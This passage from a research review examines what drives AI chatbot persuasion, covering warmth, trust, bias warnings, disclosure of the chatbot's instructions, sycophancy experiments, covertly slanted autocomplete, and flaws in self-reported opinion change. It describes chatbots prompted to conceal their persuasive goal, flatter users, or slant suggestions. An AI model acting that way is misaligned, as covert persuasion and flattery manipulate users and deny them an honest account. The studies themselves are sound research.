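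Ratings can also fall without a matching fall in persuasion. In a small experiment reported in *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people wore a virtual-reality headset and held four conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against their opinions. In two of the conversations, the chatbot received data on the participant's heart rate and pupil size, and instructions to adapt its tone to their state. Participants learned about this only halfway through.

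Before the disclosure, participants rated the adaptive chatbot at 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness and the ordinary one at 2.33. Across all four conversations, the adaptive version also moved opinions 0.57 points further on a 7-point scale, so the version rated more persuasive also changed opinions more. After the disclosure, these ratings fell by about 1.6 points in the researchers' model, while opinion change did not detectably fall. With 24 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate drop in opinion change. The disclosure also always came at the same point in the session, so something else about the later conversations may have lowered the ratings. One participant whose opinion had not moved told Wei and colleagues that the chatbot's points were "quite valid".

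Trust can move in the opposite direction from a chatbot's effect. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), some chatbots shared the participant's political identity but disagreed with them, while others had the opposing identity but agreed. These conversations reduced polarisation, but in an exploratory analysis, people trusted AI less after them than after talking with a chatbot from their own side that agreed with them. Trust in AI is different from perceived convincingness. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), a warning about bias lowered the AI's rated persuasiveness by 0.31 standard deviations but general trust in chatbots by only 0.10.

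### Why ratings given afterwards can't establish cause

Most experiments ask for ratings after people have restated their opinions. In 2024, Argyle and colleagues ran two experiments in which GPT-4 argued against participants' positions on immigration or political topics in schools. Participants then answered the policy questions again and said how confident they were in their views and how likely they would be to vote for a candidate who agreed with the AI. After that, they rated from 1 to 5 how persuasive the AI's message or conversation had been.

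When participants rated how persuasive the AI was, they had just answered questions from which they could tell whether they had been persuaded, and this could have influenced the rating. Asking for the rating first wouldn't solve the problem. People would still know whether the conversation had changed their mind, and those who had just called the AI persuasive might adjust their opinions to match.

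In some studies, the question people are asked after the conversation depends on whether their opinions changed. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested chatbots that argued against conspiracy theories people already believed. In the first experiment, with 1,290 participants, people whose belief had fallen explained what they had found persuasive, and everyone else explained why they had not been persuaded. The researchers report that, in these explanations, larger falls in belief were linked to factual arguments, not to rapport or storytelling. This agrees with their experimental finding that the only instruction that greatly weakened the chatbot's effect was to avoid facts and arguments. But the explanations alone would be weak evidence about causes, because people gave them after any change in belief and in reply to different questions.

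Statistical adjustment doesn't solve this problem. In its simplest form, a mediation analysis of a rating multiplies two numbers: how much the persuasive chatbot raises the rating, and how much higher later opinion is for each extra point of rating among people in the same group. Random assignment to a chatbot makes the first number a causal effect, but the second remains a correlation because the ratings themselves weren't randomly assigned.

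Suppose liking a chatbot has no effect on opinion, but people like it half a point more for every point they end up agreeing with it. A chatbot that moves opinions by 10 points will then raise liking by 5. Suppose also that liking and opinion vary equally from person to person and correlate at 0.5 within each group, so each extra point of liking goes with half a point more of later agreement. Multiplying 5 by 0.5, a mediation analysis would give an estimate that 2.5 of the 10 points, or 25% of the effect, passed through liking, although the true figure is zero.

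When agreement raises the rating linearly and the rating does not affect agreement, the analysis wrongly attributes part of the effect to liking. That share equals the square of the correlation between the rating and later opinion within each group, so at a correlation of 0.7 it is about half.

Feeling convinced could also raise several ratings at once. The fundraising experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues may show this. They instructed the AI to use one technique, giving concrete facts about what a donation achieves, and participants rated it 10.3 points higher than the professional canvassers on that technique. But it led by even more on helping people make a specific plan to give (15.0 points) and on drawing them into growing commitments (12.6). Participants also rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to. The AI may have used the planning and commitment techniques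 without instructions, or participants may have credited a persuasive partner with techniques it barely used.

A general sense of having been convinced can't explain every rating. Slowing the AI down raised its human-likeness rating while lowering the others. In the second petition study, participants could also broadly tell the strategies apart, since each tended to score highest on the experience it was meant to produce. People do notice particular features of a conversation, but their ratings may combine these with an overall impression that already depends on whether they changed their mind.

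### Whether people who like a chatbot more change their minds more

None of these experiments reports a correlation between how much each person liked a chatbot and how much their opinion changed. Teng and colleagues compared only average ratings, and the correlations in the petition experiments are across conditions rather than individual people.

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) also compared averages, but studied decisions instead of opinions. Its 274 American participants talked with an AI that asked for a charitable donation, tried to get money out of them for no particular cause, or recommended a hotel. Beforehand, some completed a tutorial in which they played a language model in training, while others watched a video about the history of AI. The tutorial lowered the odds of being persuaded by 42% overall, and persuasion rates were lower in all three scenarios.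 But in the hotel scenario, people who had taken the tutorial rated the AI as more ethical (5.57 compared with 4.88). The evidence that the tutorial reduced persuasion is weaker for the hotel scenario than overall, because the paper does not claim that the drop in each scenario was significant.

When people rate their attitudes to AI before the conversation, persuasion can't have raised the rating. Across their four studies, Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade, whether they heard the case for a conspiracy theory or the case against it. Each additional standard deviation of trust was associated with a 5.4-point wider gap in belief change between those two groups. Frequent users of AI, however, were harder to persuade. People who trust AI may differ from others in many ways, so raising someone's trust wouldn't necessarily make them easier to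 persuade. In the trolley experiment with students and older adults, general trust in AI did not predict reversals, but that study was much smaller.

Some studies ask participants directly how much their opinion changed. In *Talk2AI*, Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026) published 3,080 conversations with 770 Italian adults, who each talked with the same AI model once a week for four weeks. After each conversation, participants rated how much it had changed their opinion and how much it had felt like talking with a human. These two ratings could correlate simply because some people give high scores to everything. One participant gave 100 out of 100 for how convinced they still were of their initial arguments and 50 for how much the conversation had changed their opinion, so it is hard to say whether they had been persuaded. The study also had no neutral conversation for comparison.

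Public data from the experiments by Argyle and colleagues could answer the question better. About 2,500 people received a persuasive message or conversation, though the main article doesn't report how persuasive they found the AI. With that many people, a near-zero correlation between each person's rating and their opinion change would have a margin of error of only about 0.04. Everyone with a clear initial opinion also heard the opposing side, so the results wouldn't mix people who were challenged with people who heard their own view repeated. Comparing the averages for the four kinds of message would reveal little, because their effects were all around 2.5 to 4 points and the researchers found no clear differences between them.

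A weak correlation between liking and measured opinion change can understate the link between liking and persuasion, because people's answers also drift on their own. Suppose the true persuasive effect varies between people with a standard deviation of 10 points, and drift adds unrelated variation with a standard deviation of 15. A correlation of 0.5 between liking and true persuasion would then appear as a correlation of only 0.28 between liking and measured opinion change. Researchers would also have to adjust for people's initial opinions.

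Participants in the expert-persuader experiments had about four conversations each on average, so researchers could also check whether the same person's opinion changed more in the conversations they enjoyed more. That would remove the effect of some people being generous raters or generally easy to persuade. It would not show whether enjoying a conversation changed people's opinions or changing their opinions made them enjoy it more.

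## Experiments that change how the chatbot is perceived

If people change their minds because they like or trust a chatbot, making the chatbot more likable or less trusted should change how much it persuades them. Researchers have tested this by changing a chatbot's manner, voice and readiness to agree, as well as what people learn about it beforehand. They assign people to versions at random, so a difference in persuasion between versions can't arise just because people who like chatbots are easier to persuade.

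These experiments produce two results, a change in the perception and a change in opinion. Dividing the second by the first estimates how much the perception matters:

$$\text{effect of one point of liking} = \frac{\text{difference in opinion change between versions}}{\text{difference in liking between versions}}$$

If a friendlier version of a chatbot scores 10 points higher for liking and moves opinions 2 points further, the estimated effect of each point of liking is 0.2 points of opinion. This estimate assumes that friendliness affects opinion only through liking. If the friendlier version also writes longer replies or uses different arguments, some of the 2 points may come from those differences. An implausibly large estimate suggests that the assumption is wrong.

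### Warmth and voice

*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) varied a chatbot's warmth while keeping its arguments the same. In the study, 407 British adults read about a fictional city that faced flooding, where experts recommended setting money aside for the risks of a new flood barrier. Participants decided whether to approve the budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. An AI assistant then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks.

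All four versions of the assistant used the same prewritten arguments. One version was plain, and a warm version added greetings, emojis and praise such as "Great question". A contextualised version explained the arguments with analogies from the participant's work, studies or hobbies. The fourth combined the warm and contextualised styles.

Participants rated the warm assistants as warmer and the contextualised ones as more personal. Neither warmth nor contextualisation significantly affected trust. The plain assistant reduced confidence in the experts the most. Warmth alone made the assistant 7.2 points less persuasive than the plain version, and contextualisation alone made it 7.1 points less persuasive. The version with both was 3.6 points less persuasive, but this difference was not significant.

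The evidence that warmth doesn't help is stronger than the evidence that it does harm. The two separate effects were only just significant, and neither was significant after the researchers adjusted for the length and readability of the replies. Warmth lowered persuasion by about 1.5 points when averaged over the versions with and without contextualisation, but the 95% interval ran from roughly −6 to 3, so a small benefit is still possible.

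Liking should have been fairly likely to work as a mental shortcut here, since participants knew nothing about the city and had no stake in the decision. But even the assistants without added warmth scored 4.5 out of 7 for warmth, so the experiment didn't test a cold or rude chatbot. Emojis are also only one way to express warmth, and Yazan and colleagues suggest the emojis may have made the assistant seem less competent.

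In a much larger experiment, AI callers with male or female voices debated politics with 4,300 American adults. *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the voice's gender made no meaningful difference to persuasion. Earlier research had found gender gaps in political persuasion, but in human conversations it is hard to tell whether such gaps come from the voice or from what men and women say, because the two usually vary together. *The Sound of Persuasion*, the researchers' own summary, explains that they separated the two by giving every AI caller the same prompt and assigning the voice at random.

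Век's *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), a Russian newspaper report, describes an experiment in which GPT-4o argued against participants' positions on either defence spending or aid to the poor in calls lasting two to three minutes. It spoke through 14 synthetic voices with various accents. On average, opinions moved towards the AI's side, and they moved further on defence than on aid. In an exploratory analysis, female voices were slightly less persuasive when they argued for positions that people traditionally associate with men.

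Voices can suggest expertise and authority, so this experiment is more relevant to credibility than to liking. If the male voices sounded more authoritative, this had little effect on persuasion. But listeners may have found the male and female callers equally authoritative, in which case the experiment couldn't show whether authority matters.

### Warnings about bias and purpose

Other researchers left the chatbot unchanged but told people something about it before the conversation. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six economic misconceptions, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Over three exchanges, ChatGPT then tried to persuade each person of the view most academic economists hold.

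One group received no warning. Another read that AI systems may be biased, with no mention of a party. Two more groups read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. The stronger of these warnings added facts about the political donations and statements of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and a photo of him with a politician from that party. For example, Republicans read that Altman had donated to Joe Biden's campaign, while Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Donald Trump's inaugural fund.

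The partisan warnings made people see ChatGPT as biased against their party, but most of its persuasive effect remained. Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by an average of 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points after the milder partisan warning and by 0.86 after the stronger one, which is 28% less than without a warning (95% interval 16% to 40%).

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* compared two kinds of disclosure. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults talked with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies, chosen because AI had been fairly persuasive on them in the 2025 experiments. Everyone read that the conversation came from a campaign promoting the policy. One group saw no label, a second saw a prominent notice that the content was AI-generated, and a third saw the notice and the chatbot's instructions, which told it what to argue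 for, to use facts and evidence, and to conceal its goal.

The AI label made no detectable difference to how far opinions moved, which was 12.6 points without it and 13.1 with it. After adjustment, the difference was 0.1 points, and its 90% interval (−2.0 to 2.1) was well within the ±3.7-point limits the researchers had set in advance. But participants learned almost nothing new from the label, since 98% to 99% of every group said they had talked with an AI. Of those who saw no label, 30% wrongly remembered one.

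The experiment therefore can't show whether it matters if people think their partner is an AI or a human. But the paper cites earlier work by Boissin and colleagues, who found that conversations were similarly persuasive either way. The title of *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* states the result for written messages.

When the chatbot's instructions were revealed, participants' opinions moved only 6.3 points, about half as far as in the other two groups. Participants also rated the chatbot as colder and more manipulative, and viewed the campaign behind it less favorably.

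A more general warning may work about as well. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some participants that AI models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate, and may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans in total, one about housing and one covering 15 political topics, the warnings reduced opinion change by 48% (95% interval 37% to 60%).

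In the second experiment, some people also learned which side the AI would take. The general warning reduced opinion change by 3.2 points and the more specific one by 3.5, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a useful benefit from the extra information.

The 48% reduction is an average of percentages. In points, warnings reduced opinion change by a modest 2.1 on a 0–100 scale, pooled across the experiments. Opinions moved by an average of 8.4 points without a warning, so dividing 2.1 by 8.4 would suggest a reduction of only about a quarter. The two calculations weight topics differently, and the 8.4 is very uncertain (0.5 to 16.3).

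The next table compares changes in opinion with changes in how people saw AI. Warmth and trust are on 0–100 scales unless the table gives standard deviations.

| What people learned beforehand | Effect on opinion change | Effect on warmth or trust |
|---|---|---|
| The AI may be biased against their party (stronger warning) | 28% smaller | General trust 0.10 SD lower |
| They are talking with an AI | No detectable difference | Warmth 1.4 points higher (not significant) |
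| The AI's purpose and instructions | About 50% smaller | Warmth 5.0 points lower |
| AI can be prompted to persuade | 48% smaller | General trust 0.8 points lower (not significant) |

Lower warmth and general trust are unlikely to explain most of the reductions in opinion change. Revealing the instructions reduced opinion change by 6.8 points relative to the AI label alone. For lower warmth to explain this, each one-point drop in warmth would have to reduce opinion change by 1.4 points. For lower general trust to explain the bias warning's effect, a drop of one standard deviation in trust would have to reduce opinion change by about 2.2 standard deviations, but the whole conversation moved opinions by only 0.84 standard deviations in the group that received no warning.

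Trust in the particular chatbot may have fallen more than trust in AI generally. The bias warning lowered ratings of the chatbot's persuasiveness about three times as much as it lowered general trust. That larger drop is closer to the warning's effect on opinion, but people rated the chatbot's persuasiveness after restating their opinions.

The warnings may have worked by making people argue back. DiGiuseppe and Robison used an AI judge to compare pairs of transcripts, and found that people who had received the stronger bias warning wrote more and were more argumentative. They showed little sign of dismissing the chatbot or disengaging, as they might have if they were using its supposed bias as a shortcut for rejecting what it said. People who had seen the chatbot's instructions also reported more counterarguing and sent slightly more messages. They may also have been reluctant to admit that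 they had changed their minds after learning that the chatbot was trying to persuade them.

None of these experiments included a neutral conversation, so the percentages may understate how much the warnings reduced persuasion. Suppose 3 of the 12.6 points in the group without a label would have occurred anyway, for example through regression to the mean. Revealing the instructions would then have cut the persuasive effect from 9.6 points to 3.3, or by about two-thirds instead of half. The bias experiment has the same problem, because it selected people who agreed with a misconception. The comparisons between groups are still fair, because the warnings were assigned at random.

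### Chatbots that agree with their users

*Sycophancy* is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its user. A more sycophantic chatbot may be more likable, but it also gives different arguments, so experiments on sycophancy can't isolate the effect of liking. They can still show whether the chatbots people prefer influence them more, and whether that influence reinforces or changes their views.

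*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites two earlier studies in which people trusted and preferred sycophantic responses. Rathje and colleagues (2025) found that political conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and increased their certainty. In a study of personal conflicts by Cheng and colleagues, sycophantic AI left users more confident in their own position and less willing to repair the relationship.

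How worrying these results are depends on which AI models the researchers compared. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) notes that ordinary models had no effect on political attitudes in the study by Rathje and colleagues, but models explicitly told to be sycophantic, or to avoid sycophancy, sometimes changed them. Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic AI with one designed to be the opposite, so some of the gap in willingness to repair a relationship could have come from the second AI making people more willing.

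Conlon and Schwardmann included a condition with no conversation. Their 1,510 American participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much money to share with a stranger, how to invest, or how strongly to support a policy that would raise household incomes but cause inflation. They first indicated which way they were leaning. Before some of the decisions they talked for about three minutes with an ordinary chatbot or a more sycophantic one, and before others they had no conversation.

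Even the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's initial leaning. For the more sycophantic version, the figure was 77%. The researchers then measured whether conversations pushed people with opposite leanings further apart:

$$\text{change in polarisation} = \text{effect on people leaning up} - \text{effect on people leaning down}$$

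The ordinary chatbot lowered the answers of people leaning up (towards a higher answer, such as sharing more money) by 0.113 standard deviations and raised those of people leaning down by 0.103. Polarisation therefore fell by 0.216, so decisions became less extreme. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had expected the opposite. With the more sycophantic chatbot, polarisation fell by only 0.033, which was not significantly different from zero.

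The more sycophantic chatbot left people's decisions about where they would have been without a conversation. People who talked with it nevertheless ended up about 0.18 standard deviations more polarised than people who talked with the ordinary chatbot. Without the group that had no conversation, it would have been easy to conclude from this difference that the sycophantic chatbot had made people more extreme.

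The balance of arguments explains the difference between the two chatbots better than liking does. Participants rated the more sycophantic one 0.03 points less enjoyable on a 5-point scale, a statistically significant but tiny difference. Across tasks, the share of arguments that supported the participant's leaning predicted the change in polarisation better than agreement did, and flattery was the weakest predictor. A chatbot that mostly agrees can still mention something a person has overlooked. The ordinary chatbot also made answers more accurate in tasks with a correct answer.

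Decisions about investing or sharing a few dollars may differ from the polarised political issues and arguments with friends that Rathje, Cheng and their colleagues studied. People have more of their identity at stake in those subjects, and Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that sycophancy could do more harm there. Sycophancy could also make people surer without making their choices more extreme. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the ordinary chatbot raised people's certainty that they had chosen well by 0.12 to 0.14 standard deviations, and the more sycophantic one raised it further.

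Conlon and Schwardmann also describe a study by Sun and Wang that comes closer to testing trust itself. When an AI agreed with people without flattering them, their trust in it rose, but their attitudes to self-driving vehicles stayed largely the same.

### Strengthening a view and reversing it

The effect of liking may depend on whether a chatbot strengthens or reverses an opinion, because people tend to like being challenged less than being agreed with.

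Naveed and Fain randomly assigned 200 Americans to one of four chatbots. An "objective" chatbot was told to put accuracy first, disagree when appropriate and stay respectful. The other three were ordinary, mildly sycophantic and strongly sycophantic. Participants discussed stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics.

On 5-point scales, people rated the objective chatbot lower than the ordinary one for respect (by 0.78), satisfaction (0.64) and trust (0.52). They did not rate either sycophantic chatbot significantly higher than the ordinary one, perhaps because the ordinary one was already very agreeable. On three standard tests, its answers matched the user's stated view 72% to 80% of the time.

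Despite these differences in ratings, opinions changed about equally often with all four chatbots. The table gives the percentage of discussions with each outcome. A view counts as stronger if it moved away from the middle of the scale, and most other changes were towards the middle.

| Chatbot | Any change of opinion | Stronger view | Other change | Lower confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 36.1 | 19.0 | 17.1 | 13.9 |
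| Ordinary | 37.7 | 28.3 | 9.4 | 3.6 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 35.7 | 28.0 | 7.7 | 7.0 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 38.9 | 26.4 | 12.5 | 9.7 |

A count of all changes doesn't show how the kinds of change differed between chatbots. With the objective chatbot, nearly half of the changes were something other than a stronger view, compared with a quarter for the ordinary one. The odds of becoming less confident were also about 5 times as high with the objective chatbot, though the estimate is imprecise (95% interval 1.9 to 13.6). The objective chatbot, which people liked least, may therefore have been better at making them reconsider. But confidence also fell more often with the strongly sycophantic chatbot than with the ordinary one, so loss of confidence didn't decrease steadily as sycophancy increased.

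In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, 83 participants discussed whether economic growth helps the environment. A chatbot that opposed their views changed more minds than a balanced one but had a lower average trust rating (4.56 out of 7, compared with 5.49). A chatbot that always agreed averaged 5.17.

The opposing chatbot's lead of 28 percentage points over the balanced one is statistically significant, but its 95% interval runs from about 3 to 53 points. The lead over the agreeing chatbot is reported as significant in the paper's summary table but not in its detailed results, and a calculation from the counts gives a p-value of about 0.06. The figures also count people who only became unsure as having changed position. A third of people changed position after talking with a chatbot that always agreed with them, which suggests that many of these changes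 had little to do with persuasion.

An opposing chatbot and an agreeable one give people different arguments, so these comparisons don't show whether an opposing chatbot would do better if people liked it. The flood-barrier experiment is more useful because all of its assistants argued against the experts. Among people who had first approved the experts' budget, 54% to 60% rejected it after the conversation, and the assistant's warmth made no detectable difference. Some would have switched anyway, but only 9.5% of those who had first rejected the budget switched to approving it. People don't seem to have needed a warm assistant to reverse their decisions, although the decisions were about a fictional city and not a long-held belief.

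Perceived bias affected how many people reversed their views. Among people who had firmly held an economic misconception, 34.4% abandoned it completely when they received no warning, compared with 22.1% after the stronger partisan warning. That is a relative fall of 36%, slightly larger than the 28% reduction in average opinion change. The same shift in average opinion can have a larger or smaller effect on the number of people who cross a particular threshold, so these figures don't show that credibility matters more for reversing a view than for weakening it.

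Liking could also influence opinions by affecting whether people talk to a chatbot at all. In these experiments, participants had to talk to the chatbot they were assigned. Outside a study, someone who finds a chatbot cold or partisan can end the conversation. The stronger bias warning reduced people's willingness to use AI to challenge their opinions again by 0.20 standard deviations, twice its effect on general trust. An unpopular chatbot that changes many minds in an experiment might therefore change few in everyday use, because people who disagree with it would stop using it.

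## Whether people notice that they have been influenced

Warnings and disclosures tell people about a chatbot before they talk to it. Without them, people have to notice for themselves, and they might notice any of four things.

| What a person may notice | Question that tests it | What to check the answers against |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot took a side | "Which position, if any, did the chatbot favour?" | The chatbot's instructions and messages |
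| The chatbot was trying to persuade | "Was the chatbot trying to influence your opinion?" | Its instructions, and answers about a neutral chatbot |
| Their own opinion changed | "What did you answer before the conversation?" | Their recorded answer |
| The chatbot caused the change | "What would you answer now if you hadn't had this conversation?" | The control group's average opinion |

People can notice one of these and miss another. Someone may see that a chatbot is arguing for a tax, yet believe that they became more favorable to it because they thought it over. Someone else may credit the chatbot with a change that would have happened anyway. Similar scores for liking and convincingness are not enough to answer any of the four questions, though Teng and colleagues inferred from them that people were unaware of being influenced.

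Studies that ask people whether a chatbot tried to influence them need a neutral chatbot for comparison, because some people suspect any chatbot. If 70% say that a persuasive chatbot tried to influence them, but 40% say the same of a neutral one, general suspicion accounts for much of the 70%.

### Biased writing suggestions

People have less reason to expect persuasion from a tool that finishes their sentences than from a chatbot that argues with them. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments that Williams-Ceci and colleagues ran on such tools and published in *Science Advances* in 2026. In total, 2,582 people wrote short essays on debatable subjects.

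In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Some wrote unaided. Others could press tab to accept suggestions from GPT-3.5, which were about 24 words long and slanted in favour of testing. The rest read a list of the AI's arguments before writing. Everyone was then asked their opinion of testing, mixed in with questions on unrelated topics to hide the study's purpose.

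People who saw the suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position, on a scale from 1 to 5, than people who wrote unaided. That is roughly 12 points on a 0–100 scale, about as much as a persuasive conversation moved people on British policies. The suggestions also had a stronger effect than the list of arguments.

Dolan reports that opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% of people who accepted none of the suggestions. Williams-Ceci made a slightly weaker claim to Dolan, that opinions shifted "even including" these people. These people also chose to ignore the suggestions, so they may have differed from the control group from the start.

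The second experiment, with 1,097 people, covered the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The researchers had measured participants' opinions weeks earlier. Opinions moved towards the side GPT-4's suggestions favoured, but not in the control group.

According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced". Most of them therefore seem not to have noticed that the AI took a side, although the phrase combines two judgements, and someone could find one-sided suggestions reasonable.

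Most participants also denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking or their arguments. Many may have been right that it had not changed their opinions, because an average shift of half a point could mean that a quarter of people shifted by two points and the rest did not shift at all. The denials are evidence of widespread unawareness only if many people's opinions shifted.

In the second experiment, the researchers warned some people about the bias before they wrote and told others about it afterwards. Neither measure detectably reduced the shift. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. News reports differ on how specific the warning was. Dolan describes an explicit warning about bias, while Science News compares it to the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, which would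 be a weaker test of whether warnings help. With 1,097 people divided among several groups, the experiment could also have missed a modest reduction.

Warnings about bias did reduce persuasion in the conversations about economic misconceptions, perhaps because people can argue with a chatbot. When they use a writing assistant, they work its suggestions into their own essays. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that people may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, infer their opinions from it, or have the AI's arguments freshest in mind. People who infer their opinions from their own essays would have little reason to suspect the assistant.

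### Moral advice from an early ChatGPT

*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) tested more directly whether people can tell how advice had affected them. The researchers collected the advice from an older model in December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, and participants read a transcript instead of chatting.

When asked whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, ChatGPT sometimes argued for it and sometimes against it. Each participant read one of these answers, attributed to either ChatGPT or a human moral advisor. They then judged one of two trolley dilemmas, in which saving five people meant either diverting the trolley towards one person or pushing a stranger off a bridge. Judgements followed the advice in both dilemmas, whether it was attributed to ChatGPT or to the human advisor. Yet 80% of participants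 said they would have made the same judgement without the advice.

The 80% figure alone doesn't show that anyone was wrong. If half of people would approve of the sacrifice without advice, and advice changes the minds of 10 people in every 100, then 90% would have judged the same way without it. A better test is to work out what each group says it would have thought without advice. The table shows how many people in every 100 would approve.

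| | Advised to approve | Advised to disapprove |
|---|---|---|
| Actual judgements | 60 | 40 |
| Judgements "without advice", if everyone recognises its influence | 50 | 50 |
| Judgements "without advice", if nobody does | 60 | 40 |

The researchers had assigned the advice at random, so if people could discount its influence, the judgements they said they would have made without it would not depend on which advice they had read. But these judgements still followed the advice in both dilemmas. The gap between the groups shrank significantly only when the advice about the bridge came from the human advisor. Participants were less sure about other people, and only 67% thought the others would have judged the same way without advice.

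Krügel and colleagues analysed only the 767 of 1,851 participants who correctly identified both the advisor and the advice at the end. They had planned this in advance, but it is a serious problem because people may misremember advice as agreeing with their own view. Someone who approves of the sacrifice and read advice against it might recall advice in favour and so be excluded, while someone with the same view who read advice in favour would stay in. The remaining participants would then seem to follow the advice in both their actual and their hypothetical judgements, even if it had influenced nobody.

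Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, ran a similar study in Japan with advice written by GPT-4 and analysed all 1,814 participants. Their judgements about diverting the trolley followed the advice when compared with those of a separate sample of 111 people who received none, but their judgements about the bridge did not detectably change. Advice can therefore influence moral judgements even when no participants are excluded, but the large effect on the bridge dilemma in the American study is less certain. The difference between the two studies' results could also come from culture or the wording of the advice.

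Ikeda also asked participants what they would have chosen without the advice, and counted them as influenced if this differed from their actual choice. By this measure, people who often worry about making wrong decisions were more susceptible, though they may just be more willing to admit being influenced. Trust in AI made no detectable difference. The measure misses anyone who was influenced without realising it.

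### Noticing that the chatbot has moved

A chatbot's position can also shift during a conversation. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025), about two-thirds of the 266 American participants debated a topic for at least ten minutes with a version of GPT-4o that started on the opposite side, while the rest read a fixed statement. Debating changed participants' opinions no more than reading did, but the chatbot's position moved a long way towards theirs.

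Participants noticed a good part of the narrowing between their position and the chatbot's, but underestimated it. With the ordinary chatbot, the gap narrowed by about 1.8 points on a 5-point scale, or 44% of the greatest possible change. Participants also rated how similar the two positions had been at the start and at the end. These ratings implied that the gap had narrowed by 2.3 points on a 9-point scale, or 29% of the greatest possible change. With a personalised chatbot, which knew participants' backgrounds and earlier answers, the measured change was 48% and the perceived change was 36%.

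Even the underestimate is uncertain, because the researchers measured the chatbot's final position by having the model rate its agreement with the topic after the conversation. Participants never saw that rating and could judge only by the chatbot's messages, which may have shown a smaller shift.

Jiang and colleagues discuss this result as a misperception of the AI's influence, but it concerns the chatbot's opinion, not the user's. Someone could miss that a chatbot has started agreeing with them and still know whether their own view has changed. The survey also asked participants how much their own opinion had changed. Comparing those answers with the change in their ratings would test self-awareness, though this experiment produced little influence for them to notice.

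### Why "did this change your mind?" is a poor question

Before Alabama's 2017 Senate election, a poll asked voters whether allegations of sexual misconduct against the Republican candidate, Roy Moore, made them more or less likely to support him, and 29% said "more likely". Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, argue that these voters probably meant that they supported Moore anyway. People asked how their opinion has changed often state the opinion itself instead, which is called response substitution.

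The question is also hard to answer honestly. The effect of a piece of information on one person is

$$\text{effect} = \text{opinion with the information} - \text{opinion without it}$$

and a question about change asks people to work out both opinions and compare them in a single step. Graham and Coppock recommend asking for the two opinions separately. People first state their current opinion and then say what it would have been if they hadn't known the information.

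The researchers tested both methods against randomised experiments. In one, people read about Tony Cornish, a little-known Republican politician, and some also learned that a colleague had accused him of sexual harassment. These participants rated on a 7-point scale how likely they would be to support him, then guessed how they would have answered if they had read the other version. A separate group said whether the accusation had changed their support. The table's 24% figure for Republicans comes from the corrected results in *Errata On Graham and Coppock (2021)*.

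| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Said the accusation made them less likely to support Cornish | 87% | 24% |
| Effect in the experiment | 0.0 points | −2.0 points |
| Effect according to people's guesses | −0.5 points | −1.1 points |

The accusation reduced support for Cornish among Republicans, but answers to the direct question suggested that the loss was mainly among Democrats. The guesses were more accurate but still had large errors. Republicans recognised about half of the drop in their support, and Democrats reported a drop that hadn't happened.

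Across ten pieces of information and both parties, the direct question got the direction of the effect wrong in 12 of 20 comparisons, no better than tossing a coin. The two-step method got it wrong in only three. This result somewhat overstates the accuracy of the two-step method, because its estimates reuse answers from the experiments that served as the benchmark. Many of the groups were also small, and some effects were so close to zero that their measured direction was partly due to chance.

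After talking to a chatbot, a strong supporter of a policy might say the conversation made them more supportive just to express their support. Reported change would then correlate with later opinion even if the chatbot had persuaded nobody. Graham and Coppock found that letting people state their opinion first lowered the share reporting any change by 10 percentage points. Most chatbot experiments already ask for the later opinion before anything else, so this problem may affect them less. In the Cornish experiment, however, asking for opinions first reduced the exaggeration without removing it.

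People may not remember their earlier opinion either. In research that Graham and Coppock cite, people tended to recall their past attitudes as closer to their present ones than they were. A more striking example comes from an experiment on *choice blindness*, the failure to notice a mismatch between a choice and its outcome. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a Swedish park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements from 1 to 9. A hidden paper slip then reversed the meaning of two statements but left the ratings in place. Someone who had wanted to forbid large-scale government surveillance of email now appeared to want to permit it.

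The researchers asked participants to read out these answers and explain them. Participants noticed just under half of the reversals, even including cases where they only said later that something had seemed wrong. 69% missed at least one of the two reversals. Many gave coherent arguments for the opposite of what they had said minutes earlier. The missed reversals averaged 4.4 points on the 9-point scale. People who described their moral opinions as strong were no better at noticing the reversals.

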